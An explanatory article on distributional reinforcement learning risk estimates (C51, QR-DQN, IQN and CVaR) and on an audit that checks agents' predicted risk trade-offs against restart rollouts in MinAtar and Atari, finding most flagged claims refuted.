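# When a Trained Agent's Own Risk Estimates Can Be Trusted to Guide Action

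## What is a learned risk estimate, and how is it used?

A learned risk estimate is a trained agent's prediction of how much the outcome of an action could vary and how bad the worst outcomes could be. Much of the research on these estimates is in distributional reinforcement learning, where a neural network predicts a range of possible outcomes for each available action. Engineers use these predictions to flag dangerous situations and pick safer actions. Whether the predictions can be trusted for these uses depends partly on how the network learns them.

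### From an average to a distribution

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state (for a driving agent, the positions and speeds of the cars around it) and takes an action, such as braking. It then receives a reward, a number that scores the step, and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The return is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

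The same action in the same state can lead to different returns, because other drivers, dice or mechanical faults intervene. Standard methods predict the average return of each action and take the action with the highest average, which is called the mean-greedy choice. *Going beyond average for reinforcement learning* (Gendron-Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) uses a train journey to show what an average leaves out. The trip has three five-minute segments, and once in a five-day week the train breaks down, which adds 15 minutes. The average trip takes 18 minutes, but no actual trip does, because the journey takes 15 minutes on four days and 30 minutes on the other day.

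A return distribution assigns a probability of 0.8 to the short trip and 0.2 to the long one. The average is enough for a commuter who only wants to minimise her total time on trains over a year, but she needs the distribution if she has a job interview at nine. A network's risk head is the part that outputs such a distribution for each action, or some other estimate of risk.

### Learning a guess from a guess

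A risk head is usually trained by bootstrapping, in which the agent corrects its prediction for one state using its own prediction for the next. Ordinary curve fitting would work if the true return distribution were known for a large sample of states, but it isn't. The agent could play every episode to the end and record the outcome, but in a complicated environment it rarely visits the same state twice.

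On the train this is easy to follow. At the first station the average prediction is 18 minutes, at the second 13. The two have to differ by the five minutes of the first segment, so a traveller who has just reached the second station can already correct the first prediction, without waiting to arrive. The distributional version carries two numbers along: 15 or 30 minutes at the first station, 10 or 25 at the second. In symbols, the ordinary rule (Bellman's equation) for the average return $Q$ of action $a$ in state $x$ is

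$$Q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}[R] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(X',A')],$$

where $R$ is the reward and $X'$ and $A'$ are the next state and action. The distributional rule drops the averaging:

$$Z(x,a) \overset{D}{=} R + \gamma Z(X',A').$$

Here $Z$ is the random return, and the sign in the middle means both sides have the same distribution. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) turned this into a learning procedure for deep networks. One update works as follows.

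1. The agent takes an action and records the reward and the next state.
2. The network outputs its current return distributions for all actions in that next state, and the algorithm picks the action with the highest mean.
3. The algorithm multiplies every possible return in the chosen distribution by γ and adds the reward. The result is the target.
4. Training nudges the network's prediction for the original state and action towards the target.

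Suppose the reward was 1, γ is 0.9, and the network predicts a return of either 0 or 10 from the next state, with equal chance. The target is then equally likely to be 1 or 10. Only the reward and the identity of the next state are new information from the environment. The rest of the target, including all of its spread here, comes from the network's earlier output. Bellemare and colleagues borrow a textbook phrase for this, "learn a guess from a guess", and say they expect the guesswork to do more good than harm.

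Bellemare and colleagues prove that predictions converge to the truth if the policy never changes and the updates are exact, because each update multiplies the largest remaining distance between prediction and truth by at most γ. A learning agent keeps changing its policy, and then the proof covers only the mean. In their counterexample, one state leads to a second, where one action always gives a reward of 0 and the other gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both actions have mean 0, so both are optimal. Under some tie-breaking rules, the prediction for the first state alternates forever between a certain 0 and an even chance of plus or minus 1. The predicted mean is correct throughout, but the predicted risk never settles. Bellemare and colleagues left open whether such instability arises in practice.

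### C51, QR-DQN and IQN

No network can output an arbitrary distribution, so each algorithm uses a particular format to represent one. The three standard algorithms all modify DQN, an agent that learned to play Atari 2600 games by predicting the average return for each action.

C51, the algorithm of Bellemare and colleagues, fixes the possible returns in advance and learns their probabilities. The Atari version uses 51 returns from −10 to 10, spaced 0.4 apart. A target almost never lands on this grid. If the predicted return is exactly 2, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.99, the target is 2.98, which lies between the grid values 2.8 and 3.2. The algorithm assigns 55% of the probability to the lower value and 45% to the upper. This keeps the mean at 2.98 but turns a certain return into two possible ones, so a little of the risk in a C51 prediction comes from the grid. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues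 (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, describe C51 as preserving the mean but overestimating the variance.

QR-DQN, introduced by Dabney, Rowland and colleagues in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, does the reverse by fixing the probabilities and learning the returns. The network outputs N returns, each with probability 1/N. Each output estimates a quantile, which is the return below which a given share of outcomes falls. In the simplest form of the training rule, the output for the 10% quantile rises by 0.1 of a small step whenever a target return lies above it, and drops by 0.9 of that step whenever a target lies below it. These changes cancel out only when one target in ten falls below the output, which is the definition of the 10% quantile. QR-DQN needs no fixed grid of returns, so nobody has to guess their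 range beforehand.

Dabney and colleagues also tested a simple version of the method in a two-room gridworld with wind and random missteps. They ran a fixed policy 1,000 times to find the true distribution of returns from the start state, then trained 32 quantiles over 10,000 episodes. The distance between the learned and true distributions shrank during training. Bootstrapped quantiles can therefore approximate a real return distribution, at least in a very small world with a fixed policy.

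The method in *Implicit Quantile Networks* (IQN) takes the quantile level as an extra input. Given the state and the level 0.37, for example, the network estimates the 37% quantile of the return for each action. Feeding it random levels between 0 and 1 produces random draws from the predicted return distribution. The level of detail IQN can capture depends on the size of the network and the amount of training, and no longer on the number of outputs. Plain quantile designs can predict a 20% quantile that is lower than the 10% quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) mentions variants that prevent these crossings.

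A head that outputs a histogram is not necessarily a risk head. Some of the networks in *Stop Regressing* (2024) also output probabilities over fixed values, but their targets are built from a single expected return. The width of such a histogram reflects how the designers built the target, not how much outcomes are expected to vary.

All three algorithms made agents play better. Dabney and colleagues report in the IQN paper that the median score on 57 Atari games, as a percentage of a human player's, was 79% for DQN, 178% for C51, 193% for QR-DQN and 218% for IQN. The agents trained with the three algorithms used the predicted distribution during training, but when they acted they made the mean-greedy choice, which uses only the distribution's average. The scores are therefore evidence about the averages, but very little evidence that the shapes of the distributions were accurate.

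### From a distribution to one number: CVaR

Comparing two actions by risk requires reducing each action's return distribution to a single number. The usual choice is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure common in finance, which is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Because CVaR averages returns and not losses, a higher value means a safer action.

Suppose a safe action always returns 5, and a gamble returns 2, 4, 6 or 8 with equal chance. Both have mean 5. At α = 0.25, only the worst quarter of outcomes counts, which for the gamble is the 2. At α = 0.5, the worst half counts, which is the 2 and the 4, averaging 3. The last column of the table shows a better gamble, with 1 added to every outcome.

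| α | Safe action (always 5) | Gamble (2, 4, 6, 8) | Better gamble (3, 5, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 (the mean) | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The mean-greedy rule ranks the safe action and the first gamble equally, while CVaR ranks the safe action higher. The mean-greedy rule chooses the better gamble over the safe action because its average is 6 rather than 5, but CVaR still ranks the safe action higher at both lower levels. A cautious agent here accepts an average one point lower to avoid the outcome of 3. If every outcome of the better gamble were above 5, both rules would choose it, because even its worst outcome would beat the safe action.

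When α cuts through the middle of an outcome, the definition needs a little more care. Lim and Malik, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, use the general formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_s \left\{ s - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(s-Z,\,0)\big] \right\},$$

in which the best $s$ is the α-quantile itself. For the first gamble at α = 0.4, this takes all of the 2 (25% of outcomes) and enough of the 4 to make up the remaining 15%, which gives 2.75. Over a sequence of decisions the definition splits again, into a CVaR of the whole episode's return and one that applies the measure afresh at every step.

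Estimating CVaR from a risk head takes little computation. With QR-DQN, one averages the lowest quantiles, and with IQN, one draws the random quantile levels from 0 to α instead of from 0 to 1.

### What people do with the estimate

The simplest use is to show the estimate to a person. Bellemare and colleagues published C51's predictions at a moment in a game of *Space Invaders* when three of the available actions would fire the laser too early and eventually lose the game. The distributions for those three actions had a visible lump of probability at a return of zero, unlike those for the safe actions. A person watching could take that lump as a warning, and it seems to have been a correct one, though this is only a single example.

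A second use of risk estimates is to decide when an agent should hand over control. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, trained agents to drive through simulated intersections and computed the variance of the predicted returns before each decision. The agent acted as usual unless the variance exceeded a fixed threshold, in which case a predefined backup policy took over.

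The third use is to choose actions. The agent computes the CVaR of every action and takes the one with the highest value, which is the head's risk advice. Dabney and colleagues tried this with IQN on six Atari games. Risk-averse agents did much better than the ordinary version in *Asterix* and *Assault*, but the more cautious of the two settings, CVaR at α = 0.1, did somewhat worse in *Q\*bert* and *Space Invaders*. They could not explain why caution helped in some games, but suggested that it may be a heuristic for staying alive longer. They scored the agents by average points, so the experiment does not show whether caution improved the worst scores.

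These uses require different kinds of accuracy. A threshold works only if the estimates are on the right scale. If a head doubled the spread of every distribution, the backup policy would take over far too often. The agent would still choose the safe 5 over the gamble, though, because choosing by CVaR requires only that the options be ranked correctly. A person looking at a chart probably relies on both the scale and the ranking.

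### Chance, and lack of knowledge

In everyday speech, "risk" covers two kinds of uncertainty that researchers keep apart. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, and no amount of extra training data removes it. Hoel and colleagues give the example of a car approaching an intersection where a building blocks the view, and another vehicle may or may not come out. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's own lack of knowledge, as when an agent trained only on normal traffic meets a driver going far above the speed limit. More data of the right kind would reduce it.

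A return distribution is supposed to describe only aleatoric uncertainty. Dabney and colleagues state this in the QR-DQN paper, and Bellemare and colleagues do the same for C51. A head can therefore output a narrow, reassuring distribution in a situation unlike anything in its training, which is a problem for anyone who wants a general danger signal. Approximation errors in an imperfectly trained head can also widen the distribution just as real chance does, and the two causes can't be distinguished from the output.

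Bellemare and colleagues saw hints of this from the beginning. The Atari emulator is deterministic, yet C51's predictions rarely settled on one or two values and often looked like bell curves. Some spread is legitimate even in a deterministic game. In *Pong*, the exact timing of a reward depends on internal registers that the agent cannot see, so the timing looks random to the agent. But they suspected that the bell curves came from the algorithm, which repeatedly discounts the predicted values and rounds them onto the grid.

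*When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) tests this suspicion by comparing, state by state, the return distribution that a trained agent predicts with the one that its environment produces. Users of a risk head need to know whether the risk it predicts exists in the environment, and whether acting on that prediction leads to better results than ignoring it.

Good average scores cannot settle either of them. In the earlier example of the safe action and the first gamble, a head could predict 1, 4, 6 or 9 for the safe action and 4, 5, 5 or 6 for the gamble. Both predicted means are 5, which is correct. But at α = 0.25 the predicted CVaR is 1 for the safe action and 4 for the gamble, so an agent using it to avoid risk would gamble, even though the true CVaR is 5 for the safe action and 2 for the gamble. This error would not lower the score of an agent that always makes the mean-greedy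 choice, so nobody would find it by looking at that score.

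## How can a risk claim be checked against what really happens?

The most direct check is to measure the average distance between the predicted and true return distributions over many states. Dabney and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a single start state in their windy gridworld. But the average error can be very low even when the head is wrong in the states where someone would act on its predictions. Suppose an operator reviews only the 40 states out of 2,000 that the head ranks as riskiest. If the head is off by 0.5 in each of those and perfect in the other 1,960, its average error is 0.01. Errors are also likely to concentrate in the top-ranked states, because sorting by a noisy prediction of risk moves the largest overestimates to the top.

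An average distance also counts errors that make no difference to a choice. If a head predicts every return 3 points too high for both braking and accelerating, each distribution is 3 points off, but the comparison between the two actions is still exactly right. The average distance can also fall while comparisons between actions get worse. In *Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, the revised version of the audit introduced above, Prasad (2026) gave trained heads extra training on return distributions measured in the environment. In states left out of that training, the average distance from the truth fell from 2.13 to 1.12, but the share of those states where the head provably overstated the trade-off between two actions rose from 25% to 33%.

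The audit therefore tests the comparison between actions. Anyone who displays the predicted return distribution, sets an alarm threshold on it or computes CVaR from it is treating it as an estimate of what will happen, and the audit tests whether they are right to do so. This use justifies the test despite the objection that it is unfair because nobody designed these heads to reproduce the true return distribution. Prasad accepts that the predicted spread may be only a by-product of training.

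### The excess gap

In each state, Prasad compares the two actions with the highest predicted means. If one is at least as good as the other at every quantile, from the worst outcomes to the best, it has first-order stochastic dominance over the other. Müller and Wiesel (2026) explain in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* that everyone who prefers more to less should then prefer the dominating action, however cautious they are. If neither action dominates, each is better at some quantiles, and the choice can depend on how much risk a person will accept. A prediction that neither action dominates is a risk claim.

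The excess gap measures the size of the claim. It starts from the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is easy to compute for two lists of equally likely returns. Sort both lists, pair the lowest return with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest and so on, and average the sizes of the differences. The excess gap is this distance minus the difference between the two means. In symbols, with $\theta_i(a)$ for the $i$-th of $N$ quantiles of action $a$ and $\mu(a)$ for its mean,

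$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\theta_i(a_1)-\theta_i(a_2)\right| - \left|\mu(a_1)-\mu(a_2)\right|.$$

| First action | Second action | Distance | Difference of means | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the first row, the differences are 3, 1, 1 and 3, which average 2. Both means are 5, so the whole distance is excess. In the second row, the first action is ahead by 1 everywhere, so subtracting the difference of means leaves an excess of 0. The third row is the earlier choice between the safe action and the better gamble, where the mean-greedy choice differed from the CVaR choice.

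The last row has the same distance as the first, although 4, 6, 8, 10 is better throughout, so the distance alone can't show whether there is a trade-off. *Comparing Two Samples Through Stochastic Dominance* (2022) makes the same point with a distribution that is equally far from three others. One of the three dominates it, another is dominated by it, and the third neither dominates it nor is dominated by it.

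It takes a little algebra to show that the excess gap is zero exactly when one action dominates. Go through the paired returns and add up separately the amounts by which the first action is ahead and the amounts by which it is behind. Divide both sums by $N$ and call the results $A$ and $B$. The distance is $A+B$, because it ignores the direction of each difference. The difference of means is $|A-B|$, because opposite differences cancel. The excess gap is therefore

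$$A + B - |A-B| = 2\min(A,B).$$

This is zero only if $A$ or $B$ is zero, meaning one action is never behind. In the third row, the safe action is ahead by 2 in the worst quarter of outcomes, so $A$ is 0.5. It is behind by 2 and by 4 in the two best quarters, so $B$ is 1.5. Twice the smaller of these is 1. Müller and Wiesel use the same two quantities for continuous distributions, where they are areas between two curves. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves for a wider family of Wasserstein distances that the distance is never smaller than the difference of means, so the excess can't be negative.

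*An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order* (del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán, 2017) had already measured failures of dominance with an index based on a squared version of the distance, and it included a test for whether dominance almost holds. Müller and Wiesel warn that a fixed threshold on such an index can't be used to rank options, because B can pass as better than A, and C as better than B, while C fails against A. Prasad avoids this problem by using the excess gap only to find and measure trade-offs between two actions.

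A positive excess gap does not always matter to a cautious user. For example, if one action has outcomes 5, 6, 7, 7 and another has 2, 4, 6, 8, the first has the higher mean and the higher CVaR at every level, but the excess gap is 0.5 because the second has the better best outcome. Only someone who likes gambling would care about this trade-off. The excess gap identifies states where attitudes to risk could change the choice, but a separate comparison of CVaR is needed to tell whether a particular cautious rule would choose differently.

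### Which states to test

Most agents in the audit play MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10-by-10 grid. Prasad lets each trained agent play, with a random action 5% of the time, until it has visited 2,000 different states. Prasad then ranks the states by the excess gap calculated from the head's own predictions.

Prasad draws seven states from each of seven bands of the ranking, because testing all 2,000 would take a lot of simulation and testing only the top would miss exaggerated claims further down.

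| Band of the ranking | States in the band | States tested |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 10 | 7 |
| 0.5–2% | 30 | 7 |
| 2–5% | 60 | 7 |
| 5–10% | 100 | 7 |
| 10–25% | 300 | 7 |
| 25–50% | 500 | 7 |
| 50–100% | 1,000 | 7 |

The top two bands contain the flagged states, which someone using the head as a warning system would look at first. These bands make up only 2% of the ranking but contain 14 of the 49 tested states. A plain average over all 49 would therefore describe neither the flagged states nor the agent's ordinary experience, and Prasad reports the top 2% separately from the rest.

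### Restarting the game 4,000 times

An agent rarely meets the same state twice in ordinary play, but a simulator can save a situation and restart from it. During the collection phase, Prasad stores complete copies of the game from up to 16 separate visits to each state. Restart rollouts begin from these copies.

1. Load one of the saved copies and give its random number generator a new seed.
2. Take the action under test, whether or not the agent would have chosen it.
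3. Let the agent play on with mean-greedy choices until the episode ends or 1,000 steps have passed.
4. Record the discounted return.

Each of the two actions gets 2,000 rollouts, so one state takes 4,000 and one agent takes 196,000. The measured excess gap is calculated from the returns with the same formula as the predicted gap. The study tested 2,450 states with 9.6 million rollouts. Training and auditing the MinAtar agents, together with the control experiments below, cost less than $9 of computing time because these games run very fast. The method only works where the situation can be saved and reloaded, which rules out a car on a real road.

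The rollouts need randomness, but the Atari emulator is deterministic. An agent can therefore do well by memorising a sequence of moves, as the Farama Foundation explains in its documentation for the Atari learning environments. The usual remedy is "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one. Prasad sets the probability of a repeat at 10% in MinAtar and 25% in full Atari games. In MinAtar, objects also appear at random.

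The 16 saved copies help check for hidden differences between games that look identical to the agent. When such differences exist, part of the measured spread in returns comes from mixing different situations. For each state, Prasad computes the average return of each saved copy and divides the spread of those averages by the total spread of returns. If the ratio is below 0.25, what the agent sees largely determines its prospects, and the audit reports these states separately. Because the ratio uses only averages, it would not detect two hidden situations with the same average return but different risks.

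A restart rollout also measures an action together with everything the agent does afterwards. This is correct for auditing a return distribution, which by definition depends on the agent's policy, but the result doesn't measure the danger of the action in itself. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) studied agents that repair faults in emulated computer networks. The study restarted an agent before and after an action and compared how often it went on to repair the network. Of 102 actions, 19 were harmful according to a separate check, but the rollouts gave all 19 a score of zero. In 85 of the 102 starting situations, the agent's estimated chance of success was already zero, so a harmful action could not lower it.

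### Confirmed, refuted or undecided

Even 2,000 rollouts are only a sample, so the measured excess gap is partly noise. Prasad uses one test for whether a real trade-off exists and another for whether the head's estimate of it is too high.

The confirmation test first measures how large an excess gap noise alone can produce. It randomly splits the 2,000 returns of a single action into two halves, computes the excess gap between them, and repeats this 200 times. Both halves come from the same action, so the true gap is zero and any measured gap is noise. The claim counts as confirmed if the measured gap between the two actions is larger than nearly all of the gaps between halves. The test is slightly strict because each half has only 1,000 returns, which makes the gaps between halves noisier than a gap between full samples of 2,000. In the typical state the noise limit is about 0.07, so the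 audit should detect real trade-offs larger than that.

The refutation test rejects a claim only if the head's predicted gap is larger than the largest gap the measurements could support. To estimate that limit, the test draws 2,000 returns at random from the 2,000 measured for each action, allowing repeats, and recomputes the excess gap. It does this 500 times and takes the value that only 2.5% of the results exceed. Statisticians call this bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the training method of the same name. Noise also tends to push the measured gaps upwards, which makes the test even less likely to refute a claim.

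Suppose the head predicts an excess gap of 0.40, the measured gap is 0.03, the noise limit is 0.07 and the bootstrap limit is 0.09. These measurements refute the claim and show no sign of a real trade-off. With the same measurements, a predicted gap of 0.05 would be undecided, because the prediction is too small to refute and the measured gap is too small to confirm it.

Small claims are therefore nearly impossible to refute, whether or not they are true, so the refutation rate would drop towards the bottom of the ranking even if the head's predictions were uninformative. To allow for this, Prasad also shuffles each agent's predicted gaps among its tested states and repeats the audit. This gives the refutation rate for claims of the same sizes assigned to those states at random.

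A state can be both confirmed and refuted. "Confirmed" means only that some trade-off exists, so a confirmed claim can still be much too large or much too small. If the true gap is 0.2 and the head predicts 1.0, for example, the trade-off is real but the prediction is far too large. Prasad writes that no state can receive both verdicts, but the definitions allow it, and the results of one control experiment include such states.

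### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Each game has 245 tested states for the main algorithm, QR-DQN (49 from each of five agents). If no real trade-offs existed and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 12 states would pass by chance. Prasad uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the positive results. Each test yields a p-value, roughly the share of noise-only results at least as extreme as the real one. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with a limit of $0.10 \times k/245$. It then finds the largest p-value under its limit and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. On average, no more than about 10% of the accepted results should be false.

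With only 200 random splits per state, this correction cannot confirm just a few states. By the usual formula, the smallest p-value the test can give is 1/201, or about 0.005. Confirming a single state out of 245 requires a p-value of at most 0.0004, which no state can reach. The threshold rises with the number of states confirmed and first exceeds 0.005 at 13, so the procedure confirms either no states or at least 13. For a single agent with 49 states, the same arithmetic gives a minimum of three. The published counts fit this, since each of the 15 main agents has either no confirmed claims or exactly three. Zero confirmations in a game is good evidence against widespread trade-offs of detectable size, but it would not rule out a dozen real ones. Several thousand splits per state would remove most of this limitation with little extra computation, because they need no new rollouts.

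### Two wrong audits

Prasad arrived at this design after two earlier versions had produced convincing but wrong results. In the first, the saved copy of the game included its random number generator, so every rollout from that copy played out the same way, and the audit wrongly showed all of the predicted risk to be false. Documentation from umontreal-simul, a project that publishes simulation software, explains that cloning a generator duplicates its seeds, so the clone and the original produce the same sequence of numbers. Restarting from the copy a thousand times therefore repeats a single outcome, and the measured risk of any action is either 0% or 100%.

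Prasad noticed the error because a game with randomly appearing objects can't be that predictable. Using a new seed, as in step 1 above, prevents it. The mistake is easy to miss in other studies because the code runs without an error message and the result is what a sceptic expects.

The second audit made the opposite error and confirmed two-thirds of the claims. It used 200 rollouts and accepted any measured excess gap above 0.05. But two samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly, and the Wasserstein distance adds up the sizes of the mismatches, so they don't cancel out. Suppose someone plays the gamble with outcomes 2, 4, 6 and 8 four times and gets 2, 4, 4, 8, then gets 2, 2, 6, 8 in four more plays. Both samples average 4.5, but the distance between them is 1, so the measured excess gap is 1 even though the true gap is 0.

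Prasad measured this noise in a state of the game *Breakout* where returns varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. At 200 rollouts, the excess gap between two samples from the same distribution averaged about 0.07, already above the threshold, and its 95th percentile was about 0.22. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so using 2,000 divides both figures by about 3.2, to roughly 0.02 and 0.07. The noise also depends on how much returns vary in each state, so a single threshold for all states would still be wrong, and the final audit estimates the noise separately for each one.

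### An environment with a known answer

In the MinAtar games, the final audit confirmed almost nothing, which could mean that the agents' claims were false or that the audit could not confirm even true ones. Prasad therefore built RISKYGRID, a ten-step corridor in which the right answers are known in advance. At each step, the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or gamble on a fair coin that pays 0.5 plus or minus some amount. The agent observes this amount, which is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 and varies from step to step. Both choices have the same mean, so when the amount is above 0, they differ only in risk.

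Three QR-DQN agents each trained in this corridor for 500,000 steps and then went through the same audit. The audit confirmed 143 of 147 tested states, or 97%. In the other four, the amount at stake was 0, so there was nothing to confirm. It refuted none of the 42 flagged states. The correlation between predicted and measured excess gaps was 0.92.

These gambles are large, so the audit might still miss a smaller risk. In a second version of the corridor, the amounts go down to 0.05.

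| Amount at stake | States tested | Confirmed | Average measured excess gap | Average predicted excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 0.082 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 24 | 0.148 | 0.060 |
| 0.4 | 93 | 93 | 0.350 | 0.165 |

The audit confirmed 96 to 100% of the real trade-offs at every size. The predicted gaps had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured ones but were less than half as large, so these heads put the states in nearly the right order but understated the risk.

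The controls show that the audit does not reject everything. They also show that a QR-DQN head can learn real differences in risk with ordinary bootstrapped training.

The corridor results are weaker evidence that the audit would find the kind of risk a game might contain. In the corridor, the agent sees the size of each gamble, the coin lands at once, and the result has no effect on later steps. In *Breakout*, a risky move may lead to a lost ball many steps later, depending on chance and on how the agent plays in between. Prasad acknowledges that there is no answer key for faint risks that are bound up with a game's dynamics in this way.

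The corridor is also an easier case for the statistics. Nearly every state there contains a real trade-off, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure becomes more lenient as positive results accumulate. With 137 of 147 states confirmed in the faint version, a p-value of about 0.09 was enough. In a game with 13 real trade-offs among 245 states, each would need a p-value of about 0.005. Returns also vary less in the corridor. Ten coin flips for 0.4 give a standard deviation of at most 1.3, compared with 2.3 in the *Breakout* state above, so a gap of 0.05 is easier to detect. A harder control would be to add a few delayed risks of known size to a game that otherwise has none and check whether the audit finds them.

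## Are an agent's strongest risk warnings true?

In three MinAtar games, most of the strongest warnings were false. Prasad trained 33 agents for 3 million steps each: 15 with QR-DQN, nine with C51 and nine with IQN, split evenly among *Breakout*, *Seaquest* and *Asterix*. In *Breakout*, the agent bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. In *Seaquest*, it steers a submarine to shoot enemies and rescue divers, and in *Asterix*, it collects treasure and avoids enemies. Agents of the same type in the same game differ only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the chance events during training.

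Each agent contributed 14 flagged claims, from the top 2% of its own ranking, and 35 claims from the rest of the ranking. The table shows the share of flagged claims that the audit refuted, with the share for the other claims in brackets.

| Algorithm | *Breakout* | *Seaquest* | *Asterix* |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% (20%) | 84% (15%) | 66% (5%) |
| C51 | 81% (10%) | 95% (16%) | 57% (5%) |
| IQN | 64% (7%) | 79% (7%) | 40% (8%) |

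The 95% intervals on the flagged shares extend up to about 10 percentage points either way for QR-DQN and up to 16 for the other two. They are probably a little too narrow, because they treat each agent's 14 claims as independent. Among the five QR-DQN agents in *Seaquest*, for instance, the number of refuted claims ranged from nine to all 14. Still, the pattern doesn't depend on a few bad agents, since the audit refuted at least six of the 14 flagged claims for 32 of the 33 agents.

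A refuted claim could exaggerate a real trade-off, so the number of confirmed claims also matters. The audit tested 1,617 states across the three algorithms and, after correcting for multiple tests, confirmed no claims in any game. When Prasad tested the QR-DQN agents one at a time, nine of their 735 states passed. The pooled correction could have missed a handful of real trade-offs per game, but not widespread ones of detectable size.

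The predicted and measured excess gaps were also unrelated. Their correlation was between −0.11 and 0.08 for every combination of algorithm and game, compared with 0.92 in the corridor with known gambles.

Hidden differences between games that look identical to the agent don't explain the failures. Among flagged states where what the agent could see largely determined its prospects, the audit refuted 80% of QR-DQN claims in *Breakout* and 91% in *Asterix*. *Seaquest* had only one such state, so the check provides almost no evidence there.

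### Shuffling the claims

The refutation rate falls steeply down the ranking. For QR-DQN in *Breakout* and *Seaquest*, it is about 94% in the top half-percent and close to zero below the top quarter. Some decline would appear in any case because small claims are nearly impossible to refute, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the agents are most wrong where they claim most and roughly right elsewhere.

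The size of the claims alone could explain the pattern. The audit refuted 79% of the QR-DQN agents' strongest claims (165 of 210). When Prasad shuffled the agents' claims 1,000 times, the audit refuted an average of 81% of the strongest ones. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five.

If the heads' claims had reflected even roughly where the trade-offs were, shuffling would have moved large claims away from the states that supported them, and the refutation rate would have risen clearly. It barely changed, so the low refutation rate further down the ranking is no reason to trust the modest claims there. Prasad's heading for the correlations, "Confidence Anti-Correlates with Truth", is too strong, because correlations this close to zero mean that confidence and truth are unrelated.

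However, these games may contain hardly any trade-offs. Prasad calls this the most important alternative explanation and concedes that real trade-offs may be rare when an agent plays almost greedily. In that case, shuffling only moves a false claim from one state without a trade-off to another, and the correlation compares the claims with measurement noise. Neither result could then distinguish a head that cannot detect risk from one that detects real risk but also reports a lot of false risk.

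This objection doesn't undermine the refutations, because they don't depend on the game containing any real risk. The heads predicted trade-offs far larger than 2,000 rollouts per action could support. For three of the *Breakout* agents, the average claim in the top 2% was 0.18 at the end of training, in a game where breaking one brick earns 1. In the corridor with faint gambles, the heads predicted an average gap of only 0.165 for the largest real gamble. The comparison is rough because the two environments differ in many ways, but a real risk of that size would not stand out in a ranking full of false ones.

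### When the ball is already lost

Some of the claims can be refuted without statistics. In 14 of the 70 flagged QR-DQN states in *Breakout*, which Prasad calls doomed states, the ball was already out of reach and all 2,000 futures gave the same return. The true excess gap in these states is exactly zero, yet the heads predicted wide, crossing distributions with excess gaps of up to 0.44.

In such a state, a warning that the game is lost would be correct, like the lump of probability at zero in *Space Invaders* described earlier. But here the head predicts that the two actions carry different risks, although neither changes the outcome. An operator who reviewed these agents' flagged moments would spend about a fifth of the time on choices that no longer matter.

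These cases explain little of the headline figure for *Breakout*. Any positive claim in a doomed state counts as refuted, so they make up 14 of the 59 refutations. Without them, the audit still refuted 45 of 56 flagged claims, or 80%. In Prasad's examples from *Seaquest* and *Asterix*, returns do vary, but the two actions have the same true return distribution, while their predicted distributions cross.

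### Two pretrained Atari agents

Prasad also audited two QR-DQN agents from the SB3 Zoo, a public collection of pretrained agents, because MinAtar is a simplified test bed and its agents may have been badly trained. The two agents learned the full Atari versions of *Breakout* and *Seaquest*, one game each, from 10 million frames per game. They predict 200 quantiles, while the MinAtar agents predict 51. The *Breakout* agent scores about 400 points, which matches its published performance. Prasad ran 1,000 rollouts for each action.

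| | *Breakout* | *Seaquest* |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims refuted | 14 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Other claims refuted | 0 of 35 | 1 of 35 |
| Claims confirmed | 0 of 49 | 0 of 49 |
| Average flagged claim | 0.184 | 0.021 |
| Average measured gap in those states | 0.000 | 0.008 |

The poor results in the *Breakout* column come from agents that trained in a deterministic game, without sticky actions, but the audit tested them with a 25% chance of a repeated action. They could not have learned about that randomness in training, so their errors are weak evidence about an agent that trains with it. Prasad presents the result as a measurement of the size and placement of the false risk, not as an independent replication.

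The result is still informative about the game the agents trained on, which had no element of chance. An accurate head should have predicted almost no spread, apart from what hidden details of the emulator might cause. The *Breakout* head predicted a lot of spread. The *Seaquest* head predicted very little, and most of its predictions were below the noise limit of about 0.03, so the audit could neither confirm nor refute them. The same algorithm can evidently produce large false trade-offs in one game and hardly any in another.

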